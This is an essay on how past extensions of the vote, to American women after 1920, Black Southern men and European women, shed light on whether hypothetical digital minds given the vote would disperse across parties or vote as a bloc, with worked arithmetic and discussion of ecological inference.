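# What past extensions of the vote suggest about admitting digital voters

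## How new voters change an electorate, and why digital voters raise the question

Enfranchisement means giving the legal right to vote to a group that lacked it. Most democracies reached their present electorates in steps, enfranchising poorer men, then women, and at various times racial or ethnic groups whom earlier laws had excluded. In August 1920, the Nineteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution gave the vote to women throughout the country. Corder and Wolbrecht, in *Counting Women's Ballots* (2016), call this the largest expansion of the electorate in American history. Disenfranchisement means removing the right to vote, or making it unusable, by law, fraud or force.

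Some philosophers and AI researchers now ask what would happen if the next group to gain the vote were not human. A digital mind is a computer system with the capacity for welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Examples would include a conscious AI and a working emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has yet established that any digital mind exists. If digital minds did exist and, like humans, wanted to run their own lives, they might well ask for civil rights, including the vote. A digital voter would be a digital mind with the right to vote in elections alongside humans.

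No country has given a digital mind the vote, so there are no election results to study. The closest evidence is what happened when states extended the vote to new groups. The parallel is loose, since those new voters were all human and most already lived alongside existing voters.

### What newcomers do, and what others do about it

Dispersal means that newcomers divide among the parties in roughly the same proportions as existing voters, those who already had the vote when the newcomers gained it. Bloc voting means that a large majority of a group votes for the same party or candidate. If existing voters in a town split 55 to 45 between two parties and newcomers split at about 55 to 45 too, the newcomers have dispersed. If 90 of every 100 newcomers choose the same party, they have voted as a bloc.

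Bloc voting and dispersal can overlap. Where nearly everyone already votes for one party, newcomers who do the same form a bloc and also disperse, so their arrival changes almost nothing. Newcomers' effect on the result of an election depends on how far they differ from the people already voting.

Whether new voters differ much from existing ones depends partly on what politics in that place is about. A cross-cutting division is a political division that runs through a group instead of separating it from the rest of society. Class was a cross-cutting division for women in 1920. A mill owner's wife and a mill hand's wife were both new voters, but a dispute over wages put each on her husband's side and against the other. If every new voter had been a tenant and every existing voter a landlord, a dispute over rents would have set the whole new group against the old one.

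Existing voters can also respond with backlash, an organised effort to undo an enfranchisement or its effects by violence, by law or by a change of party. The 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, a segregationist third-party candidate, is an example of backlash by a change of party. Three years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 reopened the polls to Black Southerners, Wallace won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Scholars of that election put his showing down to white voters who had turned against the Democratic administration over civil rights, as *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) recounts.

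### The arithmetic of a new group

Suppose that newcomers cast a share *n* of all the votes, and that a proportion *d* of them back a certain party. Existing voters back the same party at rate *h*. The party's share of the whole vote is then

(1 − *n*)*h* + *nd*

Without the newcomers the party would have had *h*. Subtract that, and the newcomers have moved the result by

*n*(*d* − *h*)

The effect of new voters on a result depends on the size of the group multiplied by how differently it votes from everyone else. A huge group that votes like everyone else changes the result very little, and so does a tiny group whose members all vote the same way.

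*n* is the newcomers' share of the votes cast, which can differ greatly from their share of the population. Axelrod (1972), in *Where the Votes Come From*, split a group's contribution to a party's strength into size, turnout and loyalty; the first two make up *n*, and loyalty is *d*. If newcomers and existing voters are equally numerous but 60 percent of existing voters turn out and only 40 percent of newcomers do, *n* is 40 percent, not 50. Grimmer, Marble and Tanigawa-Lau, in *Measuring the Contribution of Voting Blocs to Election Outcomes*, find that election analysts often judge a group's importance by how strongly membership predicts a person's vote, without accounting for the group's size and turnout.

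Three examples show the range. All the figures in them are invented.

In the first case, the new group is large and dispersed. Newcomers cast 40 percent of the votes and favour a party by 5 points more than existing voters do, so they raise its share by 40 percent of 5, or 2 points. A party with 46 percent among existing voters and 51 percent among newcomers would finish on 48 and lose with or without them. Two points can decide a close election, but most elections are not that close.

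In the second case, the group is a large bloc. Newcomers cast half the votes and give 95 percent of them to one party, which wins with 52.5 percent of the total even though only 10 percent of existing voters chose it. The party needs newcomers to cast at least 47.1 percent of all votes, so it would lose if opponents kept 12 of every 100 newcomers from voting and turnout among existing voters held steady. Existing voters who lose this way have a strong motive to interfere with the other side's voting, and they would need to block only a fairly small part of it.

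The third example is a small bloc in a close race. A party has the support of 48 percent of existing voters and 95 percent of newcomers. It reaches half the vote when *n*(*d* − *h*) equals the missing 2 points, so newcomers must cast 2/47 of the votes, or about 4.3 percent. If only 60 percent of newcomers backed the party, they would have to cast nearly 17 percent of the votes to bring it to half.

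Changing the turnout of a small, only mildly partisan group has almost no effect on who wins, and most people affected by current disputes over American voting rules belong to such groups. Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, consider a hypothetical state that a Democrat has just won by 51 percent to 49. The legislature adds a requirement that affects 4 percent of the electorate, a group that is 60 percent Democratic, and lowers that group's turnout by 3 points. With a million eligible voters, the law deters 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans, so the Republicans gain a net 240 votes and still lose. Grimmer and Hersh think laws should cause alarm when they target a large, politically uniform group and strongly affect its turnout. Enfranchising a whole population can fit this description because it raises the group's turnout from zero.

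Calling *n*(*d* − *h*) the effect of enfranchisement assumes that existing voters keep voting as they did before, so that *h* stays fixed. But backlash is partly a change in how existing voters vote. Suppose the small bloc again has 4.3 percent of the votes, and the party's support among existing voters falls from 48 percent to just under 46 because some of them resent the newcomers or the party's appeals to them. The party would be back at 48 percent overall, with no net gain from the bloc. The formula also leaves out how parties respond. A party may change its programme to court the new group, which would change both *d* and *h*.

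National averages can also mislead. A group that casts 10 percent of the national vote may cast 60 percent of the vote in one district, enough to choose the representative by itself. Where newcomers outnumber existing voters in a district or state, this local majority can govern them while the national result hardly changes.

### Estimating a vote that nobody can see

Applying the formula to a real election requires values for *d* and *h*, which official returns do not supply. Because ballots are secret, officials report how many votes each candidate won in each place but, with rare exceptions, not which groups cast them. Illinois was an exception in 1916 and 1920, when it counted men's and women's ballots separately. Opinion polls fill the gap for recent elections, but reliable ones barely existed in the 1920s and 1930s. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*,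 also warn that surveys are of little value where politics is racially polarised.

Researchers therefore reason backwards from the totals. Ecological inference means estimating how a group voted from the vote totals and population make-up of many districts. (The word "ecological" refers here to data about areas, and has nothing to do with nature.)

Logic alone sets some limits on how many members of a group voted. In an example from King and colleagues' introduction, a precinct has 150 Black residents, and 87 people of all races voted, so the number of Black residents who voted must lie between 0 and 87. That range is certain but not much help. The limits on a group's turnout tighten when the group makes up nearly all of a precinct. In another precinct, 88 percent of the voting-age residents were Black and 19 percent of all voting-age residents voted. Even if every white resident had voted,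 they would have accounted for only 12 of those 19 points, so some Black residents must have voted too. Black turnout was between 7 and 21 percent, but white turnout could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

To get further, researchers compare districts. In each district the party's result equals (1 − *n*)*h* + *nd*, as above. Researchers take the result from the returns and estimate *n* from the group's share of residents in the census and an estimate of turnout. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *h* and *d*. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman set out the conditions under which a straight line solves the problem. Researchers plot each district's result against the group's share of the district, draw the line that fits best, and extend it to an imaginary district that consists entirely of the group. The line's height there is the estimate of *d*. Gary King's 1997 method,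 which became the standard, combines Goodman's line with the logical limits.

The line is trustworthy only if how people vote is unrelated to how many members of the group live around them. Often the two are related, and then a pattern that holds across districts may not hold for the individuals in them. Inferring one from the other is called the ecological fallacy, and the Wallace vote illustrates it. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with larger Black populations, as expected, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties. Someone who extended the North Carolina line would conclude that Black voters preferred a segregationist. Yet in a survey at the time, 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. More likely, white North Carolinians supported Wallace more heavily where more of their neighbours were Black.

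Kuriwaki and McCartan measured the errors in estimates of this kind using North Carolina's public voter file, which lists the race and party registration of each of the state's roughly five million registered voters. They hid the individual records, estimated Democratic registration by race from precinct totals, and compared the results with the file. It showed that 73.8 percent of Black registrants and 19.5 percent of white registrants were Democrats, a gap of 54 points, but King's method estimated a gap of 72. Every method they tried overstated the gap, largely because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line. The direction of the finding was safe, since Kuriwaki and McCartan could not think of an omitted factor strong enough to erase it, but the estimated size was unreliable.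 Party registration in modern North Carolina differs from voting in the 1870s, but an estimate that some group voted 95 percent one way deserves a little suspicion when it rests on district totals alone.

Estimating women's votes poses a different difficulty, because nearly every district is about half female. The points on the plot bunch together, and the line through them could have almost any slope. Corder and Wolbrecht, who estimated women's votes in ten American states from 1920 to 1936, dealt with this by also assuming that men turned out at higher rates than women. All the surviving American evidence on registration and turnout by sex in the first elections after suffrage supports that assumption. They then checked their estimates against the Illinois counts. Their figures are much better than guesses, but they describe women as a whole and don't distinguish, for example, immigrant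 women from native-born women.

### Two precedents

Two American cases are rival precedents for digital voters. Women, who gained the vote nationally in 1920, divided among the parties much as men did and kept the vote. Black men in the South, whom Congress enfranchised in 1867, voted overwhelmingly Republican, and white Democrats drove most of them from the polls by violence and then by law. Which group digital voters would resemble, if either, depends in part on whether the issues that divide humans would also divide digital minds. It also depends on their numbers, which might not stay small for long because copying software is far quicker than raising a person.

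## American women after 1920

American women won the vote after a long campaign that split early over race. Many campaigners for women's rights had also worked to abolish slavery, and after the Civil War they hoped that Congress would enfranchise women and Black men together. Congress instead drafted the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race but not sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony refused to support the amendment because it put Black men first. They sometimes argued their case in openly racist language, and in 1869 they founded the National Woman Suffrage Association. Lucy Stone and others, who thought women should not hold up the freedmen's vote, founded the rival American Woman Suffrage Association. The two groups merged in 1890.

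Most of the early gains came state by state. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869 and kept the law when it became a state in 1890. Colorado, Utah and Idaho followed in the 1890s, then Washington in 1910 and California in 1911. Some scholars credit politicians who expected to benefit from new voters, and others credit pressure from the suffrage movement. *Bringing Politics Back In*, a chapter of *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America*, argues that both are needed to explain the results.

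Illinois women gained a partial right to vote in 1913. They could vote for president and, as Capitol Fax's *100 years ago* (2013) recounts, for mayor or alderman, but not for sheriff, state legislator or member of Congress. Women therefore marked a shorter ballot than men, and officials counted it separately.

Congress passed the Nineteenth Amendment in June 1919, and Tennessee completed its ratification in August 1920. The amendment barred the United States and every state from denying a citizen the vote "on account of sex", and it nearly doubled the number of eligible voters.

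### What politicians expected

Neither party knew how the new voters would vote in the presidential election of November 1920, and in September the *Boston Globe* described politicians of both parties losing sleep over it. Some campaigners had promised a transformation. The suffragist Anna Howard Shaw expected women's votes to reduce the need for charity, while the clergyman Robert Afton Holland thought women's suffrage would overthrow government through its effect on the family. The liquor industry had fought the suffrage amendment because it expected women to vote for Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that came into force in 1920.

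Many observers also expected women to favour the Republicans. A Republican Congress had passed the amendment, and the best-known suffragists were middle-class Protestants, a group that leaned Republican. But Corder and Wolbrecht point out that most politically active women rejected the idea of a female voting bloc and argued that women were as varied as men and would vote accordingly.

Illinois kept men's and women's ballots separate in the presidential election of 1916. The Republican, Charles Evans Hughes, beat Woodrow Wilson among both men and women there, and the gap between the sexes was only 1.6 percent, according to Sunday Magazine's *Suffrage's Cost High, Effect on Elections Nil*. If women cast two-fifths of the votes, a gap of that size would have moved the state's result by about 0.6 of a point. Sunday Magazine's *Analysis of Woman Vote in 1916 Upsets Theories* quotes J.S. Eichelberger,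 who studied the twelve states where women could vote for president that year and called the woman's vote "a miniature, an echo, of man's vote". He also calculated that eligible women voted at a rate 20 to 30 percent below that of eligible men.

The national totals cannot show which party new women voters supported in 1920. The Democratic vote was 9.1 million in both 1916 and 1920, while the Republican vote rose from 8.5 million to 16.1 million. Nearly all the new voters may have been Republican women, but the totals are equally consistent with many men leaving the Democrats and many new Democratic women replacing them.

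### Ten states and five elections

Corder and Wolbrecht tried to settle the matter for the presidential elections from 1920 to 1936. They combined election returns with census figures for Connecticut, Massachusetts, Virginia, Kentucky, Oklahoma, Missouri, Minnesota, Iowa, Kansas and Illinois, and used a Bayesian form of ecological inference. The method produces many simulated divisions of the vote between men and women, each consistent with the returns, instead of a single answer. They generally treat a difference between the sexes as firm when it appears in at least 90 percent of the simulations.

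Wolbrecht and Corder found that women took up the vote slowly and unevenly. In 1920 about 36 percent of eligible women voted, against nearly 70 percent of eligible men, according to *How Women Voted 100 Years Ago*. Women's turnout varied widely by state, from 57 percent in Kentucky to less than 10 percent in Virginia, according to an extract, published by the radio station WVXU, from their later book *A Century of Votes for Women*. (Their 2016 book puts Virginia below 5 percent.) The gap between women's turnout in Kentucky and Virginia was more than 45 points, wider than the gap between men and women in any of the ten states.

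Wolbrecht and Corder explain the range by party competition and voting rules. They class Kentucky and Missouri as competitive, Virginia and Oklahoma as one-party Democratic, and the other six as one-party Republican. In 1920 women's turnout was 39 percentage points higher in the competitive states than in the one-party Democratic ones, and men's was 32 points higher. Legal obstacles also affected women more. In states with several restrictions, such as literacy tests, long residency requirements or a poll tax (a fee for voting), women's turnout was 24 points lower than in states that required only residency, and men's was 17 points lower.

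With ten states, it is hard to separate the effects of restrictive voting laws and one-party control. Virginia, Massachusetts and Connecticut had the strictest rules and were also one-party states, while neither of the two competitive states had such strict rules. *Political Context and the Turnout of New Women Voters after Suffrage*, an earlier study by Corder and Wolbrecht (2006), found instead that competition mattered less to women's turnout than to men's. The finding on restrictive laws is more consistent, since their effect was larger for women in both studies.

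The estimated differences in party choice between women and men are small in most places. *Female Voters and the “Rum and Religion” Election of 1928*, a chapter of Corder and Wolbrecht's book (2016), gives state results for 1928 and compares them with those of the previous two elections.

| States | Dominant party in state politics | Women's vote compared with men's, 1920 to 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Iowa, Kansas | Republican | More Republican in 1920 and 1924; in 1928 the difference was firm only in Illinois |
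| Minnesota | Republican | More Republican in 1924; no firm difference in 1920 or 1928 |
| Connecticut, Massachusetts | Republican | Indistinguishable |
| Kentucky, Missouri | Neither | Similar |
| Virginia | Democratic | Similar in 1928 |
| Oklahoma | Democratic | Probably more Republican in 1928 |

Averaged over the ten states, 58 percent of women and 53 percent of men voted Republican in 1924, and 60 percent of women and 56 percent of men did in 1928. The extra Republican votes came mostly from the Midwest, where the party already dominated. Corder and Wolbrecht conclude that women were not more Republican than men across the country.

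The formula *n*(*d* − *h*) shows roughly how little this changed. Turnout in 1928 averaged 46 percent among women and 75 percent among men, so women cast about 38 percent of the votes if there were as many women as men. Multiplying that by a gap of 4 points gives 1.5 points added to the Republican share. The Republican, Herbert Hoover, won about 58 percent of the national vote. In the ten states, 56 percent of men voted for him, although a Democratic leader in Minnesota wrote to Franklin Roosevelt that Hoover's opponent, Al Smith, would have won if only men had voted.

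The letter-writer had some reason for his mistake. Smith was a Catholic from New York who opposed Prohibition, and many people expected women to turn out against him to defend Protestantism and the alcohol ban, so this election seemed the likeliest of the period to unite them. But women in Massachusetts, where 65 percent of the population were immigrants or the children of immigrants, moved strongly towards Smith. Their turnout rose by nearly 17 points, and Democrats won about 80 percent of the votes available from new women voters and former third-party supporters. In Oklahoma and Virginia, women swung to Hoover. Men in each place moved the same way and, because more of them voted, accounted for more of the change.

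The third-party supporters had voted in 1924 for Robert La Follette, the Progressive Party candidate. In most of the ten states, women were about as likely as men to vote for him, and in a few they were less likely. In Minnesota, some 230,000 men and 100,000 women voted for him. Women more often stayed with the locally dominant Republicans. Observers had again been wrong. They had expected women to favour La Follette because Progressives wanted the social reforms that women's organisations had championed.

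The largest political change of the period was a realignment, a lasting shift of voters from one party to another, as Roosevelt's New Deal built a Democratic majority. Corder and Wolbrecht estimate that by 1936, sixteen years after the amendment, Democrats in the ten states had gained about 1.5 million votes from women and the same number from men. Probably more of the men had switched parties and more of the women had not voted before.

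### Why women divided as men did

Contemporaries' explanation was that wives voted as their husbands told them. The pollster George Gallup claimed in 1940 that women would vote exactly as they were told the night before. Evidence for this was thin. When Charles Merriam and Harold Gosnell surveyed non-voters in Chicago in the 1920s, nearly 8 percent said they stayed home because they did not believe in women's voting, and only 1 percent cited a husband's objections. But these answers concern turnout, and a husband could influence his wife's choice of party without objecting to her voting. More direct evidence comes from a 1953 French survey, in which nearly a third of the women questioned said they voted with their husbands mainly because they had no interest in politics and trusted their husbands' judgment.

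Women's deference to men probably explains some of the similarity in how they voted. It does not explain the Midwest in 1924 well, when many men voted for La Follette, the Progressive candidate, and their female neighbours did not follow. Unequal turnout is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because men cast about 1.8 votes for every vote by a woman across the ten states that year, but 2.3 Progressive votes for every one by a woman in Minnesota.

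A better explanation is that husbands and wives had most of their politics in common before either of them voted. They usually shared a class, a religion, an ethnic background and a region, and women were spread almost evenly across these groups. Eleanor Roosevelt thought in 1940 that women, like men, voted as individuals whose environment and experience shaped their choices. The historian Joel Goldstein pointed out that two people who vote alike may have reached the same decision separately. The main political disputes of the 1920s, over Prohibition, religion, immigration and the economy, divided women from one another. A Catholic millworker's wife in Boston and a Baptist farmer's wife in Oklahoma had little reason to vote together, and in 1928 their states moved in opposite directions.

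Women also acquired party loyalties before they could vote. Most states in 1920 had one dominant party, and a girl growing up in Iowa heard far more from Republicans than from Democrats. Women who rarely worked outside their neighbourhood may have heard even less dissent than men did. Lawrence Fuchs saw something like this among Jewish voters in Boston in the 1950s, where men mixed more with the rest of the city and were more likely to abandon the community's usual party. The political scientist Anna Harvey adds that parties already knew how to bring voters to the polls, while women's organisations had little practice at it. So the parties recruited most of the new voters, with the strongest local party recruiting the most.

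### Sheppard-Towner and the missing bloc

For a few years politicians behaved as if women would vote as a bloc. Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act in 1921, giving states federal money for the care of mothers and infants, and the Cable Act in 1922, which separated a married woman's citizenship from her husband's. Scholars credit women's suffrage as the impetus for both. Wolbrecht's *Women's suffrage and women's institutional power* describes how candidates in city politics, where parties rewarded supporters with jobs, quickly changed their appeals to suit the new voters. No politician in 1921 knew how women would vote in the next election, and lawmakers who voted against maternity care risked losing women's support.

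Congress then let Sheppard-Towner lapse in 1929. The usual explanation is that politicians had learned by then that women did not vote as a bloc, and no longer feared them. Corder and Wolbrecht (2020) broadly accept that appeals to women faded once no bloc appeared, and say those appeals ended in the 1930s.

The dates don't fit this story perfectly. In 1928 both parties were still competing hard for women's votes, and observers remarked on how sharply the Republican campaign separated its appeals to women from its appeals to men. Yet Congress let the act expire a year later. Congress had other reasons too, since the American Medical Association had campaigned against the programme and few reforms of any kind survived the conservative 1920s. The missing bloc made the act easier to abandon, but nobody can know whether a more united female vote would have saved it.

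### Did suffrage change policy?

Suffrage could have changed what governments did even if women did not vote as a bloc. Suppose that women care somewhat more than men about public health, and that both parties respond by promising more of it. Women and men could then divide between the parties in the same proportions, with *d* equal to *h*, and election returns would show no effect of suffrage even though policy had changed a great deal.

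Two studies by economists used the different dates at which states adopted women's suffrage to look for this kind of change. *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* (John Lott and Lawrence Kenny, 1999) followed state budgets and the voting records of members of Congress from 1870 to 1940. State spending and revenue rose when women gained the vote and kept rising as more women used it, and the states' members of Congress voted more liberally. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Grant Miller, 2008) found that states that enfranchised women before 1920 sharply increased local public health spending, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths. The decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent, as one would expect if health spending was responsible.

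One objection is that states did not adopt suffrage at random. A state with a strong reform movement might enfranchise women and build clinics in the same few years, with neither causing the other. Lott and Kenny had a partial reply. The Nineteenth Amendment imposed women's suffrage on states that had declined to adopt it, so local support for reform could not explain suffrage there. Miller's reply is that spending jumped soon after the laws passed. Neither reply is conclusive, but the pattern of deaths Miller found is hard to explain as the result of a general change of mood, and his result seems more persuasive.

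Another criticism is that both studies connect a suffrage law with a later budget by assuming that politicians spent money because they feared women voters. If the first women voters were poorly organised and voted like men, it isn't clear why politicians would have feared them. The political scientist Mona Morgan-Collins argues that politicians had reason to do so only where women could mobilise around shared interests, which depended on local suffrage organisations. Where suffragists had organised well, women's votes helped progressive candidates.

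Corder and Wolbrecht's estimates would largely miss an effect of this kind, because they concern presidential elections, where an organised minority of women who punished one unsympathetic congressman would barely show. Morgan-Collins, in *Votes For and By Women*, also observes that existing analyses of the 1920 election leave out most or all of the Southern states. Her own comparison has the same type of weakness as the earlier studies, since places with busy suffrage societies probably had more progressive men too. Still, it makes sense that a group can split its vote while an organised part of it votes together, and politicians may respond to the part they can see.

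### The gender gap since 1980

The gender gap is the difference between the percentages of women and men who vote for a party. For sixty years after the amendment it was usually small, and women were often more likely than men to vote Republican. The lasting Democratic advantage among women began in 1980, when Ronald Reagan did markedly better among men than among women. According to Pew Research Center, women's turnout rate also caught up with men's for the first time in that election.

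Drawing on a century of evidence about how men and women vote, Cascio and Shenhav (2020) argue that women's votes become pivotal when three conditions hold: women vote at high rates, their preferences differ from men's, and the parties take opposing sides on those issues. At least the first condition was not met in the 1920s. Modern elections come closer to meeting all three. In Edison Research's 2024 exit poll for the television networks, 53 percent of women and 43 percent of men reported voting for Kamala Harris, the Democrat. Because women cast a little over half the votes, this 10-point gap raised the Democratic share by about 5 points, more than three times the comparable figure for 1928. Harris still lost, and women remain far from voting as a bloc, with 45 percent choosing Donald Trump.

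### Black women in the South

The Nineteenth Amendment barred states from denying women the vote because of their sex, but it left in place the poll taxes, tests and white-run registration offices that Southern states had already used to remove most Black men from the rolls. Although Congress could pass laws to enforce the amendment, *Turning Rights into Ballots* (Wolbrecht and Corder, 2020) emphasises that no government office was responsible for making sure that women could cast a ballot.

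Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina kept all women from voting for president until 1924 by applying registration or tax deadlines that had passed before ratification in 1920. Elsewhere in the South, officials concentrated on keeping Black women from voting. Segregationists had opposed women's suffrage partly because they doubted that the methods they used against Black men would work on women. In Richmond, Virginia, officials opened separate registration offices for Black and white women, assigned fewer registrars to the Black office, and challenged Black applicants more often. Newspapers then printed photographs of the resulting queues and suggested that white women hurry to register in response.

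Poll taxes also kept some white women from voting, since a family short of money often paid the husband's tax and not the wife's. White women still had a reason to support the system. The Republicans gained ground in much of the South in 1920, but Morgan-Collins notes that they gained very little in the Black Belt, the band of counties with large Black populations that ran from eastern Texas to Virginia and Maryland. She argues that white women there had an incentive to defend white supremacy, which a Republican advance threatened. Sex was a weak political division in the United States in 1920, but race was a strong one in the Black Belt, and it divided women as it did men.

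White Southerners also used violence. In October 1920 the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, reported that they were threatening Black women with guns and ropes to keep them from the polls. The worst attack came on election day in Ocoee, Florida, after a drive to register Black men and women. Poll officials turned away Mose Norman, a Black man who tried to vote. That evening a white mob went looking for him at the house of July Perry, a Black landowner who had helped with the drive. Two white men died in the gunfight that followed. The mob lynched Perry and burned the homes and churches of Ocoee's Black residents. Estimates of the number killed range from a handful to several dozen. The survivors fled, and for decades almost no Black people lived in the town.

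## Women voters in Europe

American women in the 1920s voted so much like men that admitting them did little harm to the losing parties, which might be the whole reason nobody tried to take the vote back. Europe is a harder test because in several countries there the initial gender gap in voting was wider than in the United States. It usually favoured religious and conservative parties, although socialists had often campaigned hardest for women's suffrage.

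Morgan-Collins compared Norway, Sweden, Canada, Britain and the United States and found that giving women the vote raised support for Liberal and Labour parties in four of the five. Women's tendency to vote more conservatively than men was clearest in countries with strong Catholic parties, and some of the best early evidence for it comes from Germany.

### Separate ballots in Weimar Germany

Germany's revolutionary government gave women the vote in November 1918, days after the Kaiser fell. The Social Democrats, who led that government, had demanded the reform for decades. In Bavaria, ministers discussed making women wait until after the first state election. The Social Democrats there feared that women, who made up 53.4 percent of eligible voters, would choose the Catholic Bavarian People's Party, according to bavarikon's *The Introduction of Women’s Suffrage*. The government let women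 vote in that election anyway, and most of the new voters did choose the Catholic party.

German women also voted at a far higher rate than American women did in 1920. In the national election of January 1919, 82.3 percent of eligible women and 82.4 percent of eligible men voted, according to *Wählen Frauen anders?* (Bürgeramt, Statistik und Wahlen Frankfurt am Main, 2018). The Social Democrats had hoped for an absolute majority but won 37.9 percent of the vote, according to the broadcaster DW.

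Some German districts counted men's and women's ballots separately in certain elections, as Illinois had. These counts are not a national sample, but they record women's actual votes, so there is no need to estimate them from district totals. In the districts that counted this way in 1920, women cast 59 percent of the votes for the Centre Party, the main Catholic party, and 56 percent of those for the nationalist German National People's Party. If equal numbers of men and women voted there, a woman was about 1.4 times as likely as a man to vote for the Centre.

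In 1924, Munich counted men's and women's votes separately in each precinct. *Female Enfranchisement and the Conservative Voting Gap*, on 190researchblog, summarises research by the economists Mathias Bühler and Navid Sabet, who linked those counts to the 1910 census. Support for the two Catholic parties was ten percentage points higher among women than among men. Women were generally poorer than men and might have been expected to favour the Social Democrats, but economic indicators did not explain the gap. Religion explained it better, as women's support for the Catholic parties was 4.4 points higher where the Catholic share of women was one standard deviation higher. The ten-point gap is hard to dispute because it comes from counted votes, but the religious explanation rests on comparing precincts, and patterns across precincts may not hold for individual women (the ecological fallacy).

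The Communists, in contrast to the Centre, had a more heavily male electorate than any other party. When their leader Ernst Thälmann ran for president in 1932, he won a smaller share of women's votes than of men's in every district that counted the sexes separately, according to Cosmonaut's *Frauen und die rote Fahne* (2019). The Communist platform included many feminist demands, but the historian Julia Sneeringer, whom the essay cites, found no correlation between a party's emphasis on women's issues and its support among women. The Social Democrats also did slightly better among men, though many women voted for them, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Housewives to the Ballot Boxes*.

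The Nazis also attracted more men than women at first. The political scientist Jürgen Falter, whose 1991 study of Nazi voters became the standard work, put the gap at no more than two percentage points between 1924 and 1932. By the election of March 1933 it had closed, and in some places more women than men voted for the Nazis. By then the party had softened its attacks on the churches and aimed more of its campaigning at women. According to a review of Falter's book in Svensk Tidskrift, women were as drawn to the Nazis as men were in Protestant districts, but less so in Catholic ones. Catholic women's loyalty helped the Centre Party survive the early 1930s better than the other non-socialist parties.

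A two-point gap between women's and men's support for a party moves its total by about one point. The Nazis won 37 percent in July 1932, so women's votes can hardly have caused their rise. Yet the belief that Hitler owed his success mainly to women lasted for decades, and *Das Kreuz bei den Nazis* (Altenhöner 2008) lists it among the errors that Falter corrected. There were similar arguments in Austria, which used envelopes of different colours to count women's votes separately. *Wie haben die Frauen gewählt?* (Gehmacher 2019) observes that commentators there treated the votes of the male minority as the norm and those of the female majority as the deviation. Treating men's votes as the norm makes it easy to blame women for almost any bad result.

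### The Spanish debate and the blame for 1933

Spain's Second Republic, which began in April 1931, let women stand for parliament before they could vote. The new parliament debated women's suffrage on 1 October, and its two women members, both lawyers and republicans, took opposite sides. Victoria Kent, a Radical Socialist, asked parliament to postpone it. She said she did not doubt women's ability, but they needed a few years to see what the Republic would do for them and their children. Many on the left shared the fear behind her request, that priests would tell women how to vote.

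Clara Campoamor, of the Radical Party, answered that a republic could not exclude half its citizens and that people learn freedom by using it. Most of her own party voted against her. The Socialists supplied most of the votes in favour, and right-wing deputies, who expected to gain, joined them. Suffrage passed by 161 votes to 121. Two months later its opponents proposed barring women from national elections until they had voted in local ones, and lost by only 131 to 127.

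In November 1933 Spanish women voted in a national election for the first time, and the right won. A new Catholic party became the largest in parliament, and the Socialists lost about half their seats. Many on the left blamed women. Campoamor and Kent both lost their seats, and in 1936 Campoamor published her account of the affair, *My Mortal Sin*.

Historians such as Rosa María Capel have mostly rejected the charge. Republicans and Socialists had run together in 1931 but ran separately in much of the country in 1933, while the right united. The electoral law gave most of a district's seats to whichever list came first, so the left lost seats by dividing. Anarchists had also urged workers not to vote. A reunited left won in February 1936, when women also voted.

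Even so, Spanish women may well have leaned to the right, and under that electoral law even a modest lean could have cost the left seats. Rodon, in *Did Female Suffrage Bolster Conservative Support?*, says the conventional wisdom strongly links women's suffrage to conservative voting, above all in Catholic countries. Spain has no separate counts of men's and women's votes, like Munich's, to test this. Serra Duran, in *Bridging the Turnout and Conservative Gender Gaps*, warns that earlier research on new women voters relied on totals for whole areas, and uses records of individual voters instead. Such records can show which women voted, but not how.

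### Why France waited until 1944

The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians granted women the vote when they expected to gain from it. Politicians had to face enough competition to need new voters, and they had to have some reason to think women would support them. A large suffrage movement could give them that reason by showing that women could organise and what they wanted.

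France fits this account well. The Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922 and kept blocking it until the Second World War. The Radicals, a secular republican party, were strong in the Senate and believed that women would vote as the Catholic Church wished. *Du cens à la parité* (Rauzduel, 2000) recounts many other justifications that opponents offered, including religious, historical and sociological ones. But the Radicals' electoral interest better explains why the Chamber passed the reform and the Senate did not. Teele adds that many French suffragists were themselves secular republicans. They hesitated to build a mass movement because it would have had to include Catholic women whose politics they distrusted.

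Charles de Gaulle's provisional government gave French women the vote in April 1944, when the old Senate, which had blocked the reform, no longer sat. The Senate's absence is a simpler explanation than the one in some accounts, that politicians now wanted conservative women's votes as a barrier against communism. That may have been true of some politicians, but a Communist, Fernand Grenier, proposed the measure.

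Bavaria is harder for Teele's argument to explain. The Social Democrats there expected to lose by enfranchising women and did it anyway, as did some Spanish Socialists in 1931. One could reply that refusing would have hurt a party that had demanded suffrage for decades. But if avoiding that harm counts as "expecting to gain", almost any decision would fit the argument. Teele's argument seems stronger as an explanation of why women's suffrage was delayed than of every decision to grant it.

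It also complicates Europe as a test case. If politicians kept women from voting where they most feared the result, the countries that admitted women early were partly those where fewer people in power expected to be harmed by it. French resistance to women's votes was stubborn, but it came before women were enfranchised and delayed their vote by 25 years.

### How large the gap was after the war

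Maurice Duverger's *The Political Role of Women* (1955), written for UNESCO, was the first large comparison of women's and men's political behaviour. It found few differences in how they voted, but much larger ones in every other part of political life, such as standing for office. Mattei Dogan and Jacques Narbonne, who studied French women for the same inquiry, drew the more dramatic conclusion that western Europe's post-war governments would have been very different without women's votes.

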